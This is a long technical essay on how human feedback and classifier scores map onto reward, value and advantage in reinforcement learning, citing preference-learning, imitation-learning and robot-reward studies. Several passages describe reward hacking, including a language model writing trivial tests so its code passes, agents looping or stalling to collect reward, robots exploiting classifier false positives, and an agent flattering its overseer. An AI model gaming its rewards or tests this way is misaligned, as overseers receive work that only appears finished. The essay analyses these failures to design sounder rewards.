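If people compare stretches of behavior by their advantages, a designer can learn a policy from their choices without learning a reward first. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this for any kind of task, including those that involve chance. It uses the Bradley-Terry model and scores each stretch by its discounted sum of optimal advantages.

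Fitting a separate advantage function to these choices would leave the constant undetermined. Hejna and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus for random behavior to the task, with weight α. The optimal advantage is then a simple function of the best policy:

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s)

One method replaces each advantage in the preference model with α ln π(a|s) and trains the policy to predict people's choices. Adding a nonzero constant c to every advantage in a state would multiply every probability there by e^(c/α), and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1, so the policy cannot contain the error that kept the agent at Door. Whatever the data, the learned scores are the exact optimal advantage for some reward, though not necessarily the one people have in mind.

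With unlimited preferences of the assumed kind, the method finds the best policy. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it performed as well as earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per stretch of behavior, it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

Limited data cause a different problem, because very different policies can fit them equally well. Suppose α = 1 and the data at Door compare only going forward with staying, and people choose forward 90 percent of the time. A policy that goes forward with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1 fits these choices. A policy that goes forward with probability 0.09, stays with probability 0.01 and goes back with probability 0.9 fits them too, because the fit depends only on the ratio of going forward to staying, which is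 9 to 1 in both. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term that discourages the policy from favoring actions absent from the data.

### Advantages of an imperfect policy

The optimal advantage assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. People who watch an imperfect agent may expect it to keep making mistakes. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, distinguish two quantities that earlier work had treated as the same:

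- optimal advantage = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)
- negative regret = Q^π(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q* and V* assume perfect behavior afterward, while Q^π assumes that the agent continues with the policy π that produced the data.

For the agent that flips a coin between forward and stay, going forward from Start has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9.09, or about 8.18. Its optimal advantage is 0, but its negative regret is 8.18 − 9 = −0.82. Suppose Start also has an exit with a reward of 8.5. The exit's negative regret is −0.5, so a person who expects more coin flips prefers the exit. Contrastive preference learning would treat this preference as based on optimal advantages and learn to take the exit, even though a capable agent should go forward, which returns 9.

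This failure happens even when the negative regrets are perfectly accurate. The proof by Knox and colleagues doesn't cover them, because the best available action no longer has to score 0. To address this, Cho and colleagues record which policy produced each stretch and include that policy in the preference model. They report significant improvements on MetaWorld. But their method needs policy labels, which ordinary preference datasets often lack.

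*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning steps. DPO's token scores for an unfinished solution add up to the rewards so far plus the value of the point reached, minus the value of the prompt. When two unfinished solutions stop at different points, the values of those points don't cancel. DPO's score then matches the judgment of a person who expects perfect reasoning from there on, but not that of someone who counts only the work already done or expects further mistakes. Kim and colleagues model the judgment of a person who expects further mistakes, and report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference data.

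*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) keeps the simpler optimal advantage and extends contrastive preference learning so that it can learn safe behavior from a fixed dataset.

### Reusing the score in another task

Developers may also want to combine a learned score with a reward for a new task. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied this for preferences from people who have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. They added the learned score to the new task's reward, using a weight ω:

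(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × learned score

The results depended heavily on ω and on whose preferences made up most of the data. In one simulated running task, most of the data came from people who wanted the agent to stand still, while the others wanted it to move fast. The learned score correctly gave high values to safe behavior, but it also gave high values to standing still. Lin and Brown instead learned a set of skills from the preferences and used only the new task's reward to choose among them. This method was much more robust to unbalanced data.

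An exact advantage would not by itself cause these problems. On average it equals the original reward plus the discounted change in value, so adding it to a task reward has the same effect on the best policy as adding the original reward. With the task reward included, the best action in each state no longer scores 0, so the agent must use the same discount factor that the designer used to calculate the advantage. The score must also have the right constant and scale, and comparisons may not determine either of them.

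Using an exact advantage as a reward is riskier when the environment changes. Suppose someone blocks the way from Start to Door, so that going forward leaves the agent at Start, and opens a detour to Goal. The old advantage still gives 0 for going forward, so the agent can push against the obstacle forever and collect a total of 0, the most that the old scores allow. The original reward of 10 for entering Goal would give the agent a reason to take the detour.

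## Does human feedback report reward, value or advantage?

A score trained on people's judgments estimates the quantity those judgments express, whatever the designer calls it. If people judge actions by their advantage, a "reward model" fitted to their judgments estimates advantage, and more judgments only make that estimate more accurate.

People's choices can reveal which quantity they have in mind. Suppose a person compares single moves in the Start, Door and Goal example and chooses between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The table shows how often they would pick the first move in each pair, depending on which quantity they judge.

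| First move versus second move | Judging by reward | Judging by Q-value | Judging by optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at Door versus staying at Door | over 99% | 73% | 73% |
| Forward at Start versus staying at Door | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Staying at Door versus staying at Start | 50% | 71% | 48% |

Q-values and advantages predict the same choices when both actions start from the same state, so only comparisons across states can distinguish them. In experiments on what human feedback reports, people either train an agent by rewarding and punishing its actions or choose between two recorded segments of behavior.

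### Praise as a comment on an action

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. On a three-by-three grid, the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the upper right corner, and the garden filled the other four squares. Each of 24 trials showed a different dog making one move. Participants responded on a slider that ranged from a mild shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1.

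If a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, a reward-maximizing dog can collect reward forever by walking in a loop. The dog walks up twice and right once along the path, for +3. It then walks down twice through the garden, for −2, and left to its starting point, for +1, because leaving the garden is correct. It earns +2 per lap, so it gains by never entering the house. Feedback from 39 participants made this loop worth +1.20 on average, and the loop's total was positive for 36 of them.

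Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalyzed these data and added further experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Of the 39 participants, 35 had said a dog would rather get two scoldings and four praises than nothing, so most should have expected a reward-maximizing dog to like the loop. The type of feedback made little difference. Loops with net positive reward appeared for 36 of 40 people who could give only physical rewards and punishments, and for 35 of 40 who could give only praise and scolding.

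In three later experiments with 180 people each, participants trained simulated dogs or children that learned from their feedback. Some learners maximized the total feedback, while others treated it as evidence about which action was right. Participants easily taught the second kind the whole task. They taught the reward-maximizers to stay on the path but often could not get them into the house. Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants cut the rewards these learners were exploiting. Every kind of learner could be taught the task, since simulated teachers did so by giving a large reward for entering the house and none for the steps before it.

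These loops are strong evidence that people don't give feedback as a reward to be added up. They also show that the numbers are not exact advantages. On average, exact advantages under a fixed policy equal rewards with potential-based shaping, which cannot make an unprofitable loop profitable. The dog's actual task has no profitable loops, so exact advantages would total zero or less on each lap. A surplus of 1.20 over six moves could come from advantages that are each 0.2 too high, and this constant error misleads only an agent that adds up its scores.

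However, not all participants judged the dog's actions. Feedback from 15 of the 39 closely matched a pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even one away from the house. A dog that treated this feedback as an advantage would learn to stay out of the garden but not which way to walk along the path.

People also seem to expect others to interpret punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

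### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER, a training method introduced by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009, already treated feedback as a judgment of the action. It learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction without adding up future feedback. This makes sense if the person has considered the action's consequences. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that the predictions then work like Q-values for the best policy.

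TAMER also assumes that the feedback for an action doesn't depend on how well the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way twice. A bad dog crossed the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them and a good dog took the shortest allowed route. On the third run, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that run was:

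- 9.8 if the dog had been bad
- −18.3 if it had been alright
- −10.8 if it had been good

People rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. Rewards, Q-values for the best policy and optimal advantages would have been the same for the three dogs. An advantage measured against the dog's current policy changes sign as the feedback did. Suppose crossing the green squares has a Q-value of 2, the detour has 6 and the shortest route has 9. The detour's advantage is 6 − 2 = +4 for a dog that usually crosses, and 6 − 9 = −3 for a dog that usually takes the shortest route.

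Advantage does not fully explain the feedback. Participants punished the alright dog, even though the detour has an advantage of exactly 0 for a dog that always takes it. They seem to have compared the dog with the behavior they wanted as well as with its past behavior.

If feedback reports advantage, praise for a correct action should also fade to zero as the learner masters it. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that improved and then performed perfectly for seven days. Rewards for its correct steps fell steadily but stayed clearly positive. Trainers might also give less praise because they are tired, so fading alone is weak evidence for advantage. Tiredness cannot explain why people punish a step they would otherwise reward.

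MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method called COACH around this idea. After a person responds to an action with feedback f, COACH makes the action more likely if f is positive and less likely if f is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of f. On average, this improves the agent's return whenever

f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the Q-value under the agent's current policy and v(s) is any number that depends only on the state. The trainer can thus report either Q-values or advantages.

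The researchers compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they taught the robot to stay still near a pink ball, with many quick rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was, whereas COACH would have made staying more likely. COACH learned all five behaviors they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only three. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit COACH's strengths, so the result shows that COACH can work but is weak evidence of how well it would work for ordinary users.

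*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform poorly with each of three kinds of feedback: rewards, advantages, and whether an action matches the desired policy. They proved that a modified version converges for all three, which helps when a designer doesn't know which kind a trainer will give.

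### Choosing between stretches of behavior

Most RLHF methods assume that people compare stretches of behavior by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, which is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. Without chance or discounting, this is

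regret = V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state))

where V* is the value under the best policy. A stretch has no regret if every action in it is optimal.

One example compares two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash has not happened yet. The second clip has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

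Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a delivery game. A van on a ten-by-ten grid earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

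They measured how well each model predicted these preferences by its average loss, where lower is better. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, the partial return model had 0.62 and the regret model had 0.57. These correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50, 54 and 57 percent for the choice people made. The regret model predicted better, but both models left much of people's behavior unexplained.

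The researchers also held the difference in rewards between two clips fixed and checked whether state values affected people's choices. People tended to choose the clip in which the value of the van's position improved more, which is direct evidence against partial return. This doesn't fully establish regret, because the test combined the values of the first and last positions, and people who cared only about where a clip ended could have produced a similar result.

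The regret model also needed fewer preferences than the partial-return model to learn rewards that led to good policies, although both did well with enough data. The researchers had collected some of the clips only to help the partial-return model, and without those clips it did worse than moving at random.

Judgments by regret show whether a gamble is worth taking, but comparisons of outcomes don't, even when they are error-free. Suppose a risky action gains 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action yields 0. People who judge by regret prefer the risky action even when it loses. If the possible gain were only 9, they would prefer the safe action, although comparisons of outcomes would give the same results as before.

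*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return is still appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler and much research already builds on it.

### What people expect the agent to do next

The regret model assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know the best policy and so cannot judge how far an action falls short of it. The delivery data are a partial answer, because Knox and colleagues chose a task in which the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted people's preferences better than partial return did. This result shows that people considered something beyond the rewards in the clip, but not that they had the best policy in mind.

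*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people judge an action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent will follow. For example, a road along a cliff may be the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a driver who makes mistakes.

They tested this by varying what people saw before giving their preferences. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the car crash favored caution more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015).

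The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 46 per group, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study shows that beliefs about an agent can influence preferences, but not that they are the main influence.

Dandekar and colleagues also used a grid world with cliffs to simulate the effects of wrong beliefs about how reliably an agent executes its moves. When the agent executed every move correctly, preferences from a simulated person who expected no random moves led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 if the person expected half the moves to be random. When half the moves were random, the correct belief led to −7.36 and expecting no random moves led to −8.45. But the correct belief did not always give the higher return. When 10 percent of moves were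 random, it led to 1.47, while expecting no random moves led to 3.11.

Beliefs also affect how a designer should use the learned score. Picking the action with the highest advantage is optimal only if the advantages assume good behavior afterward. Suppose the coin-flipping agent can also exit at Start for a reward of 8.5. The agent's value at Start is about 7.44, so the advantage is 8.50 − 7.44 = 1.06 for exiting and 8.18 − 7.44 = 0.74 for going forward. An agent that picks the highest score takes the exit, although walking to Goal returns 9.

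Adding up the same scores gives the right answer, since walking to Goal earns 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.56, more than 1.06. Using the exact advantages of an imperfect policy as rewards is therefore better than picking the highest one, provided that the policy stays fixed and the scores contain no added constant.

Two models from 2026 use the policy people are watching instead of the best one. Assmus and colleagues assume that people add the rewards in a stretch to the Q-value of its last action under that policy. This resembles the bootstrapped-return model. It doesn't subtract the value of the first state, so it favors stretches that begin in a good position. Kim and colleagues argue that someone judging an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue, and their model allows for people who expect further mistakes. A person who becomes more pessimistic may therefore reverse their preference.

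Assmus and colleagues' training method outperformed others in most of their tests. Like the gains from the other model, this is only indirect evidence about human judgment, because a method can train better for other reasons. Kim and colleagues also rely on psychological research showing that people imagine future outcomes and compare decisions with their alternatives.

### Approval given with foresight

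A designer can also ask for feedback that accounts for an action's future effects. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have an overseer estimate how much each action improves the agent's future prospects. This approval is added to any immediate reward. Training favors the action with the highest sum at that step and ignores later rewards and approvals, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's estimates.

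MONA is meant to stop agents from learning plans that exploit their reward over several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was much better.

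Adding up approvals over a long horizon could count the same future reward more than once. Suppose the overseer in the Start, Door and Goal example expresses approval as the discounted value of the next state. Adding the immediate reward gives the Q-value, so a one-step agent correctly goes forward in both states. An agent that adds up these Q-values with discounting gets 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for walking to Goal. This is twice the true return, because the approval at Start already includes the reward the agent later receives at Door. As when values are used as rewards, staying at Door scores even higher, at 90 in total.

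An overseer who approves only the improvement, γV(s′) − V(s), avoids the double counting. These approvals cancel over an episode, as shaping rewards do, but the cancellation also removes the overseer's influence on the agent's plans. Suppose valid tests earn 1, and the code then passes with probability 1 if the tests are trivial and 0.6 if they are thorough. The overseer values having thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.3.

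| Tests | First step, with approval | Second step, after subtracting the approved value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Trivial | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 2.0 |

A one-step agent writes thorough tests, while an agent that maximizes the total writes trivial ones, as it would without any approval. Training for one step at a time therefore helps even when the approvals contain no double counting.

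Approval must also not depend on the action's actual results. An overseer who waited to see whether the code passed would give trivial tests more approval, and even one-step training would then favor them. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in experiments that approval based on results can bring back the multi-step exploits. Approval based on foresight alone often worked well, even when noisy.

An agent trained this way will not learn a good strategy that its overseer does not recognize as good in advance. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example by giving an answer that flatters them.

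## What happens when a classifier's confidence is used as a reward?

A classifier's confidence is a correct reward when it is a calibrated probability of success and the agent receives it once, at the end of the episode. Calibrated means that 80 percent of endings scored 0.8 are successes, and likewise for every other score. The average reward then equals the success rate. If this holds for every policy the agent might adopt, the policy with the highest average reward is also the most likely to succeed.

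AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an example of a system with this objective. It rated moves by their estimated chance of winning and ignored the margin. Suppose a cautious move has a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point, an ambitious move has a 90 percent chance of winning by 20 points, and any loss is by 5 points. A program that maximizes its chance of winning plays the cautious move. One that maximizes its average margin plays the ambitious move, which averages 17.5 points against about 0.4 for the cautious one. Because a narrow win counts as much as a large one, giving up points for safety is sound play, though it can look like a mistake to spectators.

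Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward breaks this equivalence, even when the designer gives that reward only once. Suppose one plan always ends with a success probability of 0.5. Another ends with 0.99 four times out of five and with 0.01 otherwise, so it succeeds 79 percent of the time. The average logarithm is −0.69 for the first plan and −0.93 for the second, so the agent chooses the first even though it succeeds less often.

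Calibration can also disappear during training. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to a group of similar-looking endings, 80 percent of which are successes. A policy that learns to produce only the failures in that group still gets a reward of 0.8 each time.

### The sign of a score paid at every step

Giving the agent the score as a reward at every step creates a different problem. In the Start, Door and Goal example, suppose the classifier gives 0.8 at Door and 1 at Goal, and the agent receives the score of each state it enters. With γ = 0.9, an agent that hovers at Door collects 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while one that goes to Goal collects 1 and ends the episode. Hovering earns more whenever Door's score is above 0.1.

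If the reward is the natural logarithm of the same score, it is −0.22 at Door and 0 at Goal. Hovering now totals −2.2 and finishing totals 0, so an agent at Door finishes. But an agent at Start has to pass through Door to finish, for a total of −0.22. If Start also has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 0, the agent takes the exit.

The logarithm keeps the order of the states but makes the positive reward at Door negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode instead of prolonging it.

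A more accurate classifier helps if the reward is the score itself, but makes the problem worse if the reward is the score's logarithm. A perfect detector of finished tasks gives 0 at Door, so the agent earns nothing by hovering there and finishes the task. With the logarithm, the reward at Door falls without limit as the score approaches 0, which makes the exit at Start even more attractive.

### Rewards from an imitation discriminator

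The same problem affects generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D, so the agent learns to take actions that look like the expert's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent.

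Researchers have turned D into a reward in three main ways:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

The third form is the sum of the other two, which equals the log-odds of D. With a perfect discriminator, it is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes an action in a given state to how often the agent does. An agent that copies the expert perfectly gets D = 0.5 everywhere, so it earns 0.69 per step under the first form, −0.69 under the second and 0 under the third.

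*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the positive form can reward looping more than copying the expert. Its example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The imitator goes from the first state to the second, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's path to the goal.

Going from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the imitator's, so D is 0.5. Entering the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D is 0 for that move. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two because it uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison. With γ = 0.99, the totals are:

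- Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Imitator: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator is perfect for these two behaviors, but with these rewards, looping once still earns more than copying the expert whenever γ is above about 0.73.

Retraining the discriminator as the imitator loops more doesn't solve this. Half of the imitator's moves still go from the first state to the second, however many loops it makes, so the reward for that move stays at 0.69. The reward for entering the goal rises only logarithmically with the number of loops. With γ = 0.99, an imitator that has already made a million loops would still gain by making another.

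*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for a discriminator that always identifies the expert's action correctly. If the reward is a fixed positive amount for that action and zero for any other, an agent one step from the goal gets a higher discounted return by alternating between wrong and right actions than by reaching the goal, whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618.

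The positive form can also make imitation look more successful than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed upright and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. A good result on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert does.

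The same reward failed on tasks that should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent trained with the positive form completely failed to copy the experts.

The positive form also magnifies estimation error near D = 1. Its reward is 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 6.9 at D = 0.999. An overconfident discriminator can therefore give poor actions huge rewards early in training, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes. One remedy is to limit these extreme rewards.

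### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to how these methods implicitly give the agent a reward of 0 forever after an episode ends. Their fix adds the absorbing state, which the agent stays in after the episode ends, to both the expert's and the agent's recordings. The discriminator then scores that state too, and the agent keeps receiving the learned reward instead of 0.

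This removes the automatic gain from staying in the episode. If an imitator lingers, its recordings contain the absorbing state less often than the expert's, so the discriminator gives that state a high D. Ending the episode then gives the imitator a long series of high rewards. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

Jena and colleagues found a weakness in this fix. An episode can end in several ways, such as success, a crash or a broken object, but they all lead to the same absorbing state. They compared reward forms in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door first, because opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends it. The table shows success rates in percent.

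| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive form, agents almost never finished, so their episodes ran to the time limit. The third row mirrors the Hopper result. Agents solved Empty with only a constant penalty and no demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, agents trained with the learned absorbing-state reward succeeded about as often as they would have by opening a random door.

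Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, so the difference between 93 and 97 percent means little. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the absorbing-state method, with a different learning algorithm from the original. The failure of the positive form is much too large for either limitation to explain.

Jena and colleagues call the third form, log D − log(1 − D), neutral because it can be positive or negative. Their proof that it avoids both biases assumes a discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and a negative reward of the same size for any other. In real training, the discriminator usually distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's, so D is mostly below 0.5 for the agent's actions and their reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that agents trained with this form often end episodes early.

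Using a classifier's confidence as a reward can make crashing the best option for a simulated driver. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to imitate recorded traffic. An episode ends when a vehicle crashes or leaves the road, so a driver receiving negative rewards can stop them by crashing. Earlier work added 5 to every reward to encourage survival. But a better classifier makes the average reward more negative, so with a fixed offset the drivers have less reason to avoid crashing. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the offset during training to keep the average reward at a target, though the designer still has to choose that target and so decide how much to reward survival.

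Many experiments avoid the problem by fixing the episode length. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) fixed it for simulated robots but not for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where fixed-length episodes made performance much worse. On those games, both log D and log D − log(1 − D) did poorly, probably because their rewards were mostly negative, which favored ending episodes early.

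*DERAIL* (2020) isolates the bias with two tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

### What does a robot's success score mean?

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can score a video of a robot against a written instruction. This saves designers from writing a reward for every task, but the resulting "reward" may be any of several quantities. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sorted 114 methods by the question that each one's output answers. Three of these questions are easy to confuse when the output is a number between 0 and 1:

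| Question | Perfect score at Door | Suitable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task done now? | 0 | The score, once at the end |
| Will the task be done? | The chance that the current policy finishes | The discounted change in score, added to a reward for finishing |
| How far along is the task? | 0.5, after one of two moves | The discounted change in score, added to a reward for finishing |

The distinction matters when, for example, a robot drops a part it can easily pick up again. Its progress falls, but its chance of eventual success may hardly change.

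Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show how easily a progress score becomes the wrong reward. Suppose the designer pays the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent discounts later rewards. The discounted total is then

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The agent therefore maximizes its level of progress at every future step. As with the partial credit in *Tev*, it may stay in a safe, nearly finished state rather than make a risky attempt to finish.

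Tan and colleagues avoid this by using the potential-based reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a reward of 1 for completing the task. On three real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 85.0 percent with this shaping and 41.3 percent without it. Without shaping, the robots reached nearly finished states and stopped there. Errors in the estimated progress scores may have contributed to the stopping. Even so, the result is more direct evidence of lingering than the Atari cases, because the researchers changed the reward formula and the behavior changed too.

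The shaping theorem applies to only part of the reward that Tan and colleagues use. To avoid constant human monitoring, they count the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. A state whose progress is wrongly estimated at that level therefore receives as much reward as real success, and shaping cannot correct that.

*Dejavu* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a robot rewarded for looking like a successful recording could find a similar pose and "vibrate in place." The paper therefore rewards movement toward the next recorded frame and penalizes idling. Without the idling penalties, episodes became noticeably longer but success rates stayed about the same, so the effect was milder in this case.

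Many progress models also fail to detect when a robot loses progress. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled to show which parts of the task were complete at each moment. The final scores were often good. For three evaluators, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

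The moment-by-moment scores were much worse. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, detected 24 percent of the losses of progress when it received the whole video in order. When it compared two images at a time, it detected 36 percent, but two thirds of the losses it reported had not happened. In one video, a robot knocked over the shelf it was placing books on. Two of the nine evaluators shown for that video gave a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell.

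A common test misses this weakness. It checks whether scores rise over the course of successful videos, so a score that measures only elapsed time and ignores the video gets a perfect result. As with step scores for written solutions, scores with this weakness may be good enough for choosing among finished attempts, but training on them is riskier.

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address wrong moves that leave the task looking nearly finished. Their model predicts how a successful robot would move next and compares this with the actual movement, so it can penalize stalling or moving the wrong way. They report less reward hacking, including on real robots.

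### False positives that the policy finds

A score given once at the end does not reward delay, but training can still increase failures that the classifier scores as successes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Robometer, a model that estimates success from video. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's final success probability as the reward.

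Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but it also raised the share of attempts that failed and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When the reward was instead the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3 percent of attempts before training, 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, and 10.0 percent after training with the simulator's measure.

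Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time, but most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

Training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though successes scored slightly higher on average, 0.64 against 0.61. Both scored well above the average of 0.32 for all attempts, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score, the best policy under the RLHF objective, with a penalty weight β of 0.5, would raise successes from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while reducing the other failures.

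A perfect detector would score every wrong-drawer failure 0, so the problem is estimation error. Luo and colleagues reduced this error by returning objects not named in the instruction to their original positions in the simulator and scoring the new images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points in simulation, and success rose by 14.1.

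In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model's reward rose throughout training on a nut-assembly task that the agent never completed. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards mainly because the robot learned to inflate the progress they predicted. When the paper's own specialized model failed, the cause was more often that its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

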